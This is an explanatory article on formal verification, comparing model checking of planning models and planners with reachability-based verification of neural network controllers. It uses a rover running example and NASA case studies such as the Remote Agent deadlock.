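# Formal verification of neural network controllers compared with model checking of planners

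## What is being verified when a planner or a neural network controller is verified?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement, called its specification. Model checking, its best-known automatic method, dates from the early 1980s, and hardware makers now use it extensively. Engineers also apply formal verification to programs that decide what a machine does next. Some are planners, which search a model of actions for a sequence that reaches a goal. Others are controllers, which read the machine's current state and return the next control action. Many newer controllers are trained neural networks. A planner and a network can do much the same job, but the proofs about them concern different mathematical objects and rest on different assumptions.

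### A rover that plans and steers

A rover, for example, might have to drive to a rock, take a sample and send the results home. A planner chooses the route using a domain model, a hand-written description of the states the rover can be in and the actions that change them. In this model, driving to a neighboring map cell requires a stowed arm and uses one unit of battery, while sampling requires an extended arm. The planner searches the model and returns a plan, such as "drive north, drive east, extend the arm, sample".

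A small neural network steers the rover while it drives. Ten times a second, the network receives the rover's heading error and distance from the center line of the route, and returns a turn rate. The network is a controller. It is also a policy, the wider term for any rule that maps states to actions, whether a person wrote it or a learning algorithm produced it. A plan lists actions in order and gives no instruction for a state that the planner did not foresee, so it is not quite a policy.

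In their textbook on acting, planning and learning, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso describe planning as a search over predicted states and acting as a continual response to the observed state. They warn that a reactive function learned end to end is usually a "black box", difficult to explain or verify. An explicit model of actions is much easier to analyze, but it has to be written or learned first.

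### Transition systems and closed loops

Verifying a planner means proving properties of a transition system. Katoen's university lecture course *Model Checking* (2019) defines a transition system as a set of states, a set of actions, a set of initial states, a transition relation and a labeling. The transition relation lists which action can lead from which state to which next state. The labeling gives the basic facts that hold in each state, such as "in the crater" or "arm stowed". A run starts in an initial state and follows transitions, and a state is reachable if it occurs on some run.

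Planning researchers work with nearly the same object. *On-line Learning of Planning Domains from Sensor Data in PAL* (2020) defines a discrete planning domain as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a transition relation. If the rover's map has 25 cells, its battery 11 levels and its arm two positions, the domain has 25 × 11 × 2 = 550 states. A computer can visit them all in an instant, but each added variable multiplies the number of states, a problem called "state explosion".

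The steering network moves nothing by itself. Its effect depends on the plant, the control engineer's word for the physical system under control, which equations of motion describe. Write x(t) for the state at time step t, u for the controller and f for the plant. Together they form a closed loop:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(x(t)))

For the rover, let y be the offset from the center line in meters and θ the heading error in radians. At a speed of half a meter per second and a time step of a tenth of a second, a simple model of the loop is

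y(t+1) = y(t) + 0.05 sin θ(t)
θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.1 u(y(t), θ(t))

Suppose the rover is 0.2 meters to the left of the line and points straight along it, and the network returns a turn rate of −0.3 radians per second. The heading error becomes −0.03 radians, and one step later the offset starts to shrink. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a leading verification tool, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write the whole right-hand side as a single function g of the state, since fixing the controller leaves no action to choose.

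Real wheels slip, however. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, allow for this by making the next state a set of possibilities:

next(x) = { x + (F(x) + u(x) + ε) · δ : ε ∈ E }

Here F describes how the plant moves without control, δ is the length of the time step, and E is the set of disturbances the engineer allows for. A proof covers all the disturbances in E and no others.

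The closed loop is a kind of transition system, but its states are vectors of real numbers, so it has uncountably many states, whereas Katoen's definition allows at most countably many. It also has fewer choices. In a domain model, every applicable action is a possible transition, including actions that no sensible planner would pick. The controller determines the action in the closed loop, so only the starting state and the disturbances vary.

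### What a specification can demand

Verifying a planner or a neural network controller means checking whether all runs from all initial states satisfy the specification. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the verification methods it reviews for learned policies in this way. Engineers often write the specification in temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always" and "eventually".

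The simplest requirement is safety, which means that something bad never happens, such as the rover entering the crater. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the standard formal account, in which a property is a set of infinite runs and a system has the property if all its runs belong to the set. Every run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A finite recording of the rover driving into the crater is therefore enough to show that the system violates the property.

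A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that after every sample the rover eventually transmits its data. No finite recording can refute this, because the rover might still transmit. A violation is an endless run, such as one in which the rover takes a sample and then moves between two cells forever without transmitting. A safety proof shows that some condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. A liveness proof typically uses a quantity that cannot decrease forever, and shows that the system keeps decreasing it until the good thing happens.

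Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "Reach the rock without entering the crater" splits into the safety property "never enter the crater before reaching the rock" and the liveness property "eventually reach the rock". Adding a deadline turns the second into a safety property, because a run that hasn't reached the rock within, say, 200 steps has violated it for good.

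Goals with deadlines are common in work on neural network controllers, where they are called reach-avoid properties. Akinwande and colleagues define such a property with a number of steps T, a set G of goal states and a set A of states to avoid. The reach part requires that, for each initial state, there is a step no later than T at which all the system's possible states lie in G. The avoid part requires that no state reachable from the initial set within T steps lies in A. For a given initial state, the step in the reach part must be the same for all disturbances. This matters for a rover that drives straight through the goal, because disturbances can change when it arrives, but not for one that parks there.

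Stability concerns behavior around a resting point. The steering loop is asymptotically stable, a strong form of stability, if runs that start near zero offset and zero heading error stay near that point and converge to it over time. A rover that weaves from side to side forever without leaving its corridor is safe but not asymptotically stable.

Some specifications limit the probability of failure. For example, a specification might require that the rover have at most a one in 10,000 chance of entering the crater within 1,000 steps. Proving this requires a model that includes probabilities, such as the probability that a wheel slips. Because the specification concerns the distribution of runs, no single run can satisfy or violate it.

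### What proof adds to testing

Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010), in *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system*, draw the usual contrast between testing, which can show that errors are present, and model checking, which can also show that there are none. If a million random test drives produce no accident, we can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below about three in a million for drives from the same distribution as the tests. This bound is useful, but some rare combination of offset and heading could still send the rover into the crater every time.

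Katoen gives an example of an error that tests could easily miss. Two users share a bank account, and only one may access it at a time. Before entering, each user raises a flag and gives the other priority, then waits until the other's flag is down or the priority has come back. The scheme works if raising the flag and giving priority happen in one indivisible action. If the program instead sets the priority first and raises the flag afterwards, one ordering of the users' steps lets both in. The right-hand user gives priority to the left-hand user, who gives it back, raises a flag, sees no other flag and enters. The right-hand user then raises a flag, finds that the priority has come back, and enters too. This sequence of seven states is a counterexample, a concrete run that violates the specification, and an engineer can replay it to find the fault.

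Falsification searches for counterexamples without attempting a proof. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, groups it with the estimation of failure probabilities as a sampling method, separate from formal methods such as reachability analysis. Manganaris and colleagues point out that falsification needs fewer assumptions than verification and no exhaustive search of the initial states. However, failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists.

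A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound. Useful tools also return "unknown" at times. The one that Li and colleagues describe returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

### Why a larger set can prove safety but not danger

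Most "unknown" answers about neural networks come from over-approximation. The reachable set, all the states a system can enter from the given initial states, is often too complicated to compute exactly, so the verifier computes a simpler set that contains it. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) writes this as f̂(X) ⊇ f(X), where f(X) is the true set of outputs from the inputs X and f̂(X) is the computed one. A computed set is sound if it includes everything the system can reach, and complete if it includes only what the system can reach. An over-approximation is sound but generally incomplete.

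Suppose that after a minute the rover can be anywhere on the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 2) on its map, in meters, and nowhere else. A verifier that stores only the range of each coordinate treats the whole square around that line as reachable.

A crater with a radius of one meter at (4, 1) is a meter away from the square. The line inside the square is therefore clear of the crater too, and the proof is finished. A crater with a radius of half a meter at (2, 0), one corner of the square, overlaps the square, yet the rover never comes within 1.4 meters of the crater's center. The same crater at (1, 1) also overlaps the square, but there the rover can drive into it. Overlap alone therefore doesn't show whether the rover is in danger. Proving danger requires a state in the crater that the rover can certainly reach, taken either from a concrete run or from an under-approximation, a set that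 lies wholly inside the true one. To prove that the rover is safe from the crater at (2, 0), one needs a tighter outline, such as several small squares along the diagonal.

The same reasoning applies across time steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes forward reachability analysis as computing an over-approximation for each time step, which contains every state the system can reach at that step, and then checking the whole sequence for safety. An over-approximation can also prove that the system reaches its goal, because if the larger set lies entirely within the goal, so does the true set.

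### The objects that can be verified

The statement "the rover has been verified" is incomplete unless it specifies what was verified. The table lists the main candidates, with an example question for each.

| Object | Question about the rover | What a proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Domain model | Do all plans that the model permits avoid the crater? | Whether the model matches the terrain |
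| Single plan | Does this plan reach the rock before the battery runs out? | Every other plan |
| Planning algorithm | Does every plan it returns obey the model and reach the goal? | Errors in the model |
| Plan executive, the software that carries out the plan | Does it issue the commands in order and respond correctly to faults? | Whether the plan was a good one |
| Network alone (open loop) | Does it steer right whenever the rover is more than half a meter to the left? | Where the rover goes as a result |
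| Network with plant (closed loop) | Does the rover stay within a meter of the line from every permitted start? | Whether the equations match the real rover |

The four planning entries correspond to the stages distinguished by Cesta and colleagues, who also separate verification from validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks whether the model and the requirements capture what the experts know and want. A flawless planner with a wrong domain model produces plans that are correct according to the model but useless in practice. Checking a single plan is much easier than proving the planner correct, because a plan is a finite list that a checker can replay against the model, whereas the planner is a complex search program with an enormous range of possible inputs.

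Whether a planning domain model is safe depends on whether the claim covers everything the model permits or only the plans that achieve a given goal. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) defines a safe domain as one from which a sound planner can produce only plans that satisfy the safety property. In its example, the model lets a microwave oven start with its door open, which leads to an error state, so a model checker that ignores the goal reports a counterexample. A planner with the goal of heating food would never return that sequence, because it does not heat anything, and would close the door first.

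Verification of a neural network controller can cover the network alone or the network together with the plant, the physical system it controls. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, first treats the network alone, bounding its outputs over a set of inputs. In a closed loop, each output influences the next input, so looseness in the bounds compounds from step to step. A result about the network alone does not imply one about the closed loop, or vice versa. A network that always steers a rover toward the center line may steer too hard and send it off the opposite side. Absurd outputs in some region of the input space do no harm if the closed loop never enters that region.

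## How does model checking examine a planning model?

To model check a planning model, an engineer translates it into a transition system, writes the requirement in temporal logic and runs a search over the reachable states. The search ends with a proof or a counterexample, unless it runs out of time or memory first. A rover model with 30 states is small enough to check by hand.

### From actions to transitions

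Many planners read models written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a PDDL domain contains object types, predicates and action schemas with preconditions and effects. A separate problem description lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. Preconditions must hold before an action starts, and effects are the changes it makes.

Suppose the rover can be at its base, on a ridge or at a study site, with the ridge between the other two. Its battery holds 0 to 4 units of charge, and its antenna is either stowed or deployed. That gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 states. The rover starts at its base with 4 units of charge and the antenna stowed. The first draft of the model has four action schemas.

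| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to a neighboring place | Charge is at least 1 | Position changes, charge falls by 1 |
| Recharge | Rover is at base | Charge becomes 4 |
| Deploy | Antenna is stowed | Antenna becomes deployed |
| Stow | Antenna is deployed | Antenna becomes stowed |

The translator first grounds the schemas, replacing their parameters with actual objects. "Drive" becomes four actions, one for each direction between neighbors. Then, for every state, the translator adds a transition for each action whose precondition holds. From the initial state, driving leads to the ridge with charge 3, deploying changes only the antenna, and recharging changes nothing. Shrinah and Eder point out that all current methods need a grounded model and a specific initial state, so a proof covers only this map and this initial state.

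Real planning languages are harder to translate, partly because activities overlap in time. *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, by Havelund, Groce and colleagues, describes a translator from the language of NASA's Aspen planner to that of the model checker Spin. The translator turns each activity into a process with two indivisible steps, a start and an end. For example, drilling can start only when the data buffer is free and empty, and its end step marks the buffer as full. Spin tracks the order of these steps but not how long the activities last.

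### Writing the requirement in temporal logic

Three combinations of temporal operators cover most of what the rover needs, where p is any condition on the state:

- AG p: on every run, p always holds.
- AF p: every run eventually reaches a state where p holds.
- AG EF p: from every reachable state, it is possible to reach a state where p holds.

A means "on all runs", E means "on some run", G means "globally", and F means "finally". Pecheur's *Model Checking for Autonomy Software* gives the example AG (tank = empty ⇒ valve = closed), which requires the valve to be closed whenever the tank is empty.

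The rover has to obey two rules. The antenna rule, AG ¬(ridge ∧ deployed), forbids the rover from being on the ridge with its antenna deployed, because the wind there could break the antenna. The return rule, AG EF base, requires that the rover always have some way back to base. AG AF base would be too strong, because it would require the rover to eventually return whatever it does, and the model allows it to stay at the site forever, deploying and stowing its antenna.

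These formulas belong to computation tree logic (CTL), which can refer to the different futures that branch from a state. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes one run at a time. It can express the antenna rule as G ¬(ridge ∧ deployed), which must hold on every run, but it cannot express the return rule, because a single run does not include the roads the rover did not take. LTL can also express some properties that CTL cannot, so neither logic is more general than the other, as Pecheur notes.

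### Searching the states

The simplest search is breadth-first. The checker visits the initial state, then all states one step away, then all states two steps away, and records how it first reached each one. Because it visits states in order of distance, the first bad state it reaches gives a shortest counterexample.

In the draft model, the search finds a two-step violation of the antenna rule: deploy, then drive. The engineer adds a precondition that the antenna must be stowed before driving and runs the checker again. It returns another two-step counterexample, drive then deploy, so the engineer also forbids deploying on the ridge and runs a third search.

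| Steps from the start | New states (position, charge, antenna) |
|---|---|
| 0 | base 4 stowed |
| 1 | base 4 deployed; ridge 3 stowed |
| 2 | base 2 stowed; site 2 stowed |
| 3 | base 2 deployed; site 2 deployed; ridge 1 stowed |
| 4 | base 0 stowed; site 0 stowed |
| 5 | base 0 deployed; site 0 deployed |

The next round adds no new states. The rover can reach 12 of the 30 states, and none of them has it on the ridge with the antenna deployed. This proves the antenna rule for runs of any length, including endless ones, because every run stays within these 12 states.

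To check the return rule, the checker works backward from the set of six reachable states at base, repeatedly adding every state from which one action leads into the set. This adds the two ridge states, then the state at the site with charge 2 and the antenna stowed, then the one with charge 2 and the antenna deployed. Two states remain, both at the site with charge 0. The rover is stuck there because it cannot drive without charge and cannot recharge away from base. The shortest way into this trap takes four drives, for example to the ridge, to the site, back to the ridge and to the site again.

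### A counterexample that no planner would return

Like the microwave oven that starts with its door open, the stranded rover is a false alarm if the planner's goal is to return to base, because nothing that follows those four drives leads home. Shrinah and Eder call such a run an invalid planning counterexample. Their concern is that engineers will restrict the model needlessly to get rid of it. If the engineer allowed driving to the site only with a full battery, for instance, the rover would never be stranded, but it would never visit the site either, since it arrives on the ridge with at most 3 units. (Requiring 3 units for that drive does work.)

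Havelund and colleagues similarly warn that a planning model contains many runs that never reach the goal, which they call "blind alleys", and that a claim about all runs has to exclude them. They usually ask Spin instead to prove that no run reaches the goal, so that any counterexample is a plan. In their small drilling example, Spin's first plan transmitted data before drilling, because the transmission activity did not check whether the buffer held any. After they corrected this, Spin found no plan, because drilling and transmission together used all 100 units of power that the battery and one recharge supplied, and the model also required a reserve of 10.

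Shrinah and Eder's remedy is to add the goal to the property. Let p be the safety condition and g the goal. The checker then has to prove

¬(F ¬p ∧ F g)

so a counterexample must both violate p and reach g. They also add "the goal has not been reached" to the precondition of every action, which ends each run at the goal.

For the rover, p means that it is not at the site with charge 0. The goal has to be something like "back at base after visiting the site", because "at base" is true before the rover has moved and would end every run at once. The model therefore needs an extra yes-or-no variable that records the visit. It now has 60 states, of which 14 are reachable, and no run through the stranded states reaches the goal, so the check succeeds. Without the added precondition it would fail, because the rover could visit the site, return to base, recharge and only then strand itself.

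The main example in Shrinah and Eder's paper is a diver who has to photograph an underwater cave and come out again. When no goal was specified, Spin returned a counterexample in which the diver swam in with a single oxygen tank and could not swim back. When the goal mentioned only the photograph, the diver took it and was trapped. When the goal was complete but the plan could continue after reaching it, the diver finished the job, went back into the water and drowned. With the full goal and a stop once it was reached, Spin searched exhaustively and found no counterexample. The planner MIPS-XXL found none either.

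This more precise search visits more states than an ordinary one when an error lies closer to the start than the goal does, because it must continue past the error to look for the goal. If the model contains no errors, stopping at the goal can save work, and Spin visited fewer states in the reported experiments. The proof covers one initial state and one goal, and it assumes a planner that returns no redundant plans, such as ones that continue after achieving the goal. It also offers little assurance about plans that are interrupted. For example, if the rover is on the ridge with charge 1 on its way home and mission control sends a new goal, "go to the site", a correct planner will strand it. For a rover that takes new orders along the way, the unconstrained return rule is the right one to check.

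### State explosion and its remedies

A model of one rover with twelve states is easy to search, but ten such rovers operating independently have 12^10 reachable combinations, about 62 billion. According to Pecheur, K processes with N states each can have up to N^K combined states.

Havelund and colleagues ran into state explosion when they checked the planning model of the Earth Observer 1 satellite, which has well over 100 activities. They used a mode of Spin that saves memory by storing only a few bits for each visited state, at positions computed from the state's description. Two different states can share the same bits, so Spin may skip one and miss an error. Their larger run covered 2.5 billion states in 2.6 days on one processor but still did not cover the whole model, so this kind of search is a very thorough test rather than a proof.

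Symbolic model checking handles whole sets of states at once. A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents a set as a chart of yes-or-no questions about the bits that encode a state. It merges identical parts of the chart and leaves out questions that make no difference. For the set "on the ridge with the antenna deployed", the diagram contains questions about position and antenna but none about charge, so it stays the same size whether the battery has five levels or five million. The checker computes all successors of a set in one operation on diagrams, adds them to the set and repeats until the set stops growing.

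Burch, Clarke and colleagues used this method in *Symbolic model checking* (1990) to handle systems with more than 10^20 states. The time and memory required depend on the size of the diagrams, which is often modest but can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Pecheur reports one comparison on a small model taken from the planner of NASA's Remote Agent, in which the symbolic checker SMV needed about 0.05 seconds and its competitors needed about 30.

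Partial-order reduction cuts the number of action orders a model checker has to explore. Suppose a spacecraft switches on ten instruments that do not affect one another. The 3,628,800 possible orders pass through 1,024 different states in total, and all end in the same state. If the property does not depend on which instrument comes first, the checker can follow a single order and visit 11 states. Alur, Brayton and colleagues, in *Partial-Order Reduction in Symbolic State-Space Exploration*, describe this as exploring one representative of many equivalent interleavings. The reduction would not apply to the rover's "drive" and "deploy", because the antenna rule depends on what happens between them.

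The best technique depends on the model. In *Combining Partial-Order Reduction and Symbolic Model Checking to verify LTL properties*, Vander Meulen and Pecheur (2011) observe that BDDs work poorly when processes run mostly independently, while partial-order reduction works well. Their algorithm combines the two for LTL formulas without the "next step" operator, whose meaning depends on individual steps, because the reduction does not preserve the number of steps.

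**Bounded checking.** In 1999, Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, replaced the diagrams with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of yes-or-no variables that make a formula true. The checker picks a number of steps k and writes a formula whose solutions are exactly the bad runs of up to k steps:

Init(s0) ∧ T(s0, s1) ∧ … ∧ T(s(k−1), sk) ∧ (Bad(s0) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sk))

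Here Init describes the initial states, T the transitions and Bad the violations. For the first draft of the rover, the formula has no solution with k = 1 but has one with k = 2, which describes the run "deploy, drive". If the formula has no solution for a given k, a longer run could still reach a violation. In the repaired model, every reachable state can be reached within five steps, so k = 5 would be enough for a proof, but the engineer rarely knows a sufficient k for a large model.

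Property directed reachability (PDR), first published as IC3, removes the bound. Vlačić (2026), in *Beyond Lemma Sharing*, explains how PDR builds a series of sets called frames. The first frame contains the initial states, and frame i over-approximates the states reachable in at most i steps. When the last frame contains a bad state, a SAT solver looks for a state in the previous frame that leads to it in one step. If there is none, the algorithm removes the bad state and as many similar states as it can. If there is one, the algorithm tries to remove that predecessor first. A chain of predecessors that reaches an initial state is a counterexample. Once two neighboring frames are equal, no transition leads out of the set they describe. That set contains the initial states and no bad ones, so the property holds for runs of every length.

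In the repaired rover model, the antenna rule needs almost no work of this kind because it holds at the start and no action can break it. The claim that the rover is never on the ridge with charge 0 is also true, but proving it takes more work. A rover at the site with charge 1 satisfies the claim but would break it with its next drive, so PDR has to exclude that state, then the ridge with charge 2, which leads to it, and so on. PDR might end with the rule that the charge is odd on the ridge and even everywhere else. Every action preserves this rule, and checking that takes only one step per action.

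PDR is now central to hardware verification, and researchers have adapted it to planning. A PDR implementation called rIC3 won the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition. PDR's final set of states also serves as a certificate that a separate program can check. According to *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (2025), eight model checkers produced such certificates in the previous year's contest, and verifying them took little extra time.

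An abstract model leaves out some variables and allows every transition that is possible for some value of the missing ones. It is an over-approximation, so if it has no bad run, neither does the full model. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) describes a method that starts with a coarse model and adds the details needed to rule out bad runs that the full model does not allow.

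An abstract model of the repaired rover that tracks only the antenna has two states. Because "deployed" could mean "deployed on the ridge", the checker returns the counterexample "deploy". In the full model, that action leaves the rover safely at base, so the counterexample is spurious. The method then adds the rover's position to the abstract model and checks again. The new model has six states, five of them reachable, and none of the five breaks the antenna rule. This completes the proof, which holds for a battery of any size because it doesn't depend on the charge.

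The same abstraction would give a wrong answer for the return rule. Without a battery that can run down, the rover can always drive home, so the abstract model satisfies a rule that the full model violates. Adding runs keeps every bad run of the full model, but it can also create a route home that the full model lacks.

The conference version of *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000) includes a test on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 one-bit latches. *Counterexample-guided Planning* (2012) uses the same refinement loop to search for plans, starting with an abstract model that has no variables. If the abstract model has a plan that fails in the full model, the algorithm adds the variables that appear in the proof of the failure. If the abstract model has no plan, the full model has none either.

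### Clocks and probabilities

Time is continuous, so a model that records it exactly has infinitely many states. The model checker UPPAAL works with timed automata, which have clocks that all run at the same speed. A transition can reset a clock to zero or compare it with a constant. If a drive takes three to five minutes, the transition that starts it resets a clock, and the transition that ends it requires that clock to read between 3 and 5. The checker groups clock readings that allow the same behavior, which leaves a finite number of cases.

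Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, translate planning problems with durations into timed automata to prove that they have no solution. They compared several tools on 397 benchmark problems, with a limit of 30 minutes each. UPPAAL proved 66 unsolvable and their own system, which includes a formally verified translation, proved 75. The model checker nuXmv proved 146 but left more than half of the problems undecided. It looks for an invariant, a condition that every step preserves, instead of exploring the states one by one.

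A Markov decision process models actions that can have several outcomes with known probabilities. The model checker PRISM computes the highest or lowest probability of an event over all choices of action. Suppose each drive has a 10% chance of using a unit of charge without moving the rover. A fixed plan to visit the site and return needs four successful drives in a row, so it works 66% of the time. Under the best policy, the rover turns back to recharge if it gets stuck on the way out, and it succeeds 81% of the time. PRISM can also check ordinary plans. *VeriPlan* (2025), a planning tool for end users, translates plans written by a language model into PRISM's input language and checks every state against temporal-logic rules.

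Refining an abstraction is harder for probabilistic models, because no single run can show that failure is too likely. In *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, Chadha and Viswanathan (2008) therefore had to work out what should count as a counterexample before they could extend the method to these models.

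## What has model checking found in real planners?

In May 1999, NASA's Deep Space 1 became the first operational spacecraft controlled by artificial intelligence software. The software, Remote Agent, came from NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Its planner worked out which activities were needed, and its executive carried out the plan by sending commands to the spacecraft's devices. A diagnosis system called Livingstone detected failures and suggested repairs. NASA researchers applied model checking to parts of all three.

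### Five errors in the executive

Two years before the flight, a team at Ames checked the core of the executive with the model checker Spin. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, 2000) describes how that core worked. The executive ran many tasks at once, and one task might need a camera on while another needed it off. To prevent such conflicts, each task first used a shared table to lock the conditions it needed. A background task, the daemon, compared this table with a database of the spacecraft's actual state. If a locked condition no longer held, the daemon interrupted the tasks that relied on it.

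The team reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model in Promela, Spin's input language. The model kept the operations on the lock table, left out most other details and included only a few tasks and conditions. Writing it by hand took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about one more week. Single runs took at most 20 seconds and visited up to 200,000 states.

The first requirement was that every task release its locks before it ended. The second was that whenever a locked condition failed, all tasks that relied on it had to end. Spin's counterexamples led the team to five errors. One violated the first requirement, three violated the second, and one only made the program run some code twice. In one case, the daemon could interrupt a task that was about to release a lock, and the task would end with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected all the code against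 such interruptions except the lines that released the lock.

Another error was in the daemon itself, which repeated three steps:

1. Compare the lock table with the database and deal with any mismatch.
2. Look at a counter to see whether anything has changed in the meantime.
3. If nothing has changed, sleep until the next change.

If a change came between steps 2 and 3, the counter went up, but the daemon was already due to sleep, so it missed the change. The team suggested making steps 2 and 3 a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

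Remote Agent's developers agreed that testing would probably have missed these errors. Most of them appear only when tasks interleave in an unusual order. Testers cannot control that order, but a model checker tries every one. All five errors in the model were also in the Lisp code. However, the team had simplified the program informally, without proving that the model preserved all its errors, so the work could not rule out other errors in the executive.

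### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of Monday, May 17, 1999. It had achieved 70% of its objectives by 7 a.m. on Tuesday, when the ground team noticed that it had not carried out a command. The executive was stuck, and the developers found the cause that afternoon. On Friday, Remote Agent achieved the remaining objectives in a six-hour run. The developers had written a patch, but the mission team decided not to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough and the error was very unlikely to recur.

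The cause was the same error as in the daemon, in another part of the code. Two tasks woke each other with signals, and one of them checked for new events and went to sleep in two separate steps. An event arrived between the steps, so the task missed it and never sent the signal the other task needed. Each then waited for the other forever, which is called a deadlock. This deadlock had not occurred in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed.

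The first Spin model could not have revealed this deadlock because it covered the lock table and the daemon, while the faulty code was in a different part of the executive that programmers wrote after the study ended. The study was meant to evaluate model checking, not to approve the software for flight, and the team lacked the resources to model the whole executive.

After the failure, the Ames team tried to find the error over a weekend without help from the developers. They knew only that it involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group modeled these lines in Java, and Java PathFinder translated the model into Promela. By Sunday, Spin had found the deadlock. Model checking was only partly responsible for this result, because members of both groups had recognized the pattern from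 1997 and already suspected the cause. They therefore knew what to model, which cut the work of abstraction to about two hours.

The event counter could grow without limit, which would give the model infinitely many states, so the team made it count 0, 1, 2 and then start again at 0. This could hide an error, because a counter that has advanced three times looks unchanged. The team later built a tool that replaces such counters with yes-or-no variables, such as "the two counters are equal". The tool uses an automatic prover to ensure that the simplified program has every behavior of the original, and possibly others.

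### Checks of planning models

The executive only carries out plans, while the domain model determines which plans are possible. The Ames researchers also hand-translated a small robot model written for Remote Agent's planner, leaving out all timing. They used it in the comparison in which SMV was far faster than Spin and a checker called Murphi. Pecheur reports in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* that the checks revealed several flaws that testing had missed.

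Pecheur gives two reasons for SMV's speed. The planner's model was a list of constraints, which SMV can accept almost unchanged, while Spin and Murphi need a large loop to simulate them. The constraints also allowed a great many possible next states, which favors a symbolic checker such as SMV.

Livingstone's diagnosis models suited SMV for similar reasons. Researchers at Ames and Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that translates them into SMV's notation, and engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center used it on a model of a plant for making rocket propellant from the Martian atmosphere. The model had about 10^50 states, all within three steps of the start, and SMV could process it in less than a minute. The engineers wrote their requirements in Livingstone's notation, so they did not have to learn SMV's.

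Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund restored timing to the model in *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*. In their example, a rover needs 5 to 20 time units to drive to a rock and 3 to 9 to pick it up. The rover and the rock are each modeled as a timed automaton. UPPAAL checks whether the rover can ever hold the rock and returns a run that matches the planner's plan. Engineers could therefore use it to check the planner as well as the model. If the planner reports that no plan exists and UPPAAL finds one, there is an error somewhere. The method worked for small models, but Khatib and colleagues considered complete planning models "much too complex" to translate.

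JPL engineers typically tested planners by running them on sample problems. In *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners* (2005), Smith, Holzmann and colleagues proposed checking the planners' input models with Spin instead. Havelund, Groce and colleagues then automated the translation into Promela and applied it to the model of the Earth Observer 1 satellite, turning about 7,300 lines into about 4,000. Two cameras shared the satellite's data recorder, and the model's designers worried that conflicting reads and writes could reach it at the same time. Spin found no such conflict, but the search did not cover the whole model. The translator left out real numbers, and users had to rewrite by hand any C++ functions that a model called.

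Cesta and colleagues found an error in the planning program itself when they checked MrSPOCK, a planner for the European Space Agency's Mars Express orbiter that was in advanced testing at the agency. MrSPOCK schedules science, maintenance and communication with Earth. Some of its rules are not in the domain model, including one that maintenance windows must be two to five orbits apart. A specialized solver, which improves plans with a genetic algorithm, is supposed to enforce these rules.

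The team wrote a translator that turns MrSPOCK's model and plans into input for the model checkers NuSMV and UPPAAL. It translates a model within minutes, which typically takes weeks or months by hand. The team then checked plans covering one to ten days, with 45 to 335 tasks, and found that MrSPOCK could break the rule about maintenance windows. The cause was a bug in the optimization process, which the team fixed by changing some of the process's parameters. Checking the domain model alone would have missed the bug, because that model did not include the rule.

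### Validating each plan

A plan validator replays one plan, without searching the domain model, and checks that each action's preconditions hold and that the last state satisfies the goal. Suppose the rover from the previous section has to visit the site and return, and the plan is to drive to the ridge, the site, the ridge and the base. The rover starts with 4 units of charge, and the validator confirms before each drive that at least one is left. The rover ends at the base with 0. The replay takes four steps, however many states the model has.

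The best-known validator, VAL, has been used in the International Planning Competition since 2002. It is a complicated program, and Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found errors in it. In one example, an action requires the fact "P OA OB", where P is a relation and OA and OB are objects. VAL also accepted the action if the state contained "P O AOB", a fact about two other objects whose names form the same string when joined. VAL could so approve a plan that does not work, although this occurred only in specially constructed examples. It also crashed on 111 problems from past competitions.

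Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote their own validator in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a mathematical proof). They defined what a valid plan is, wrote an efficient program, and then proved that the program accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. The definition takes about 50 lines, compared with 224 lines of code for the same purpose in VAL, so a person can read it carefully. Users still have to trust this definition, Isabelle itself, and the unverified code that reads the input files and displays the result. The verified validator is about as fast as VAL on most of the competition problems.

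In *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022), Abdulaziz and Koller did the same for plans whose actions have durations. This was difficult partly because the planning language, PDDL, is ambiguous. For example, it allows an object to have "either" of several types, which can be interpreted in several ways.

### Proving the planner correct

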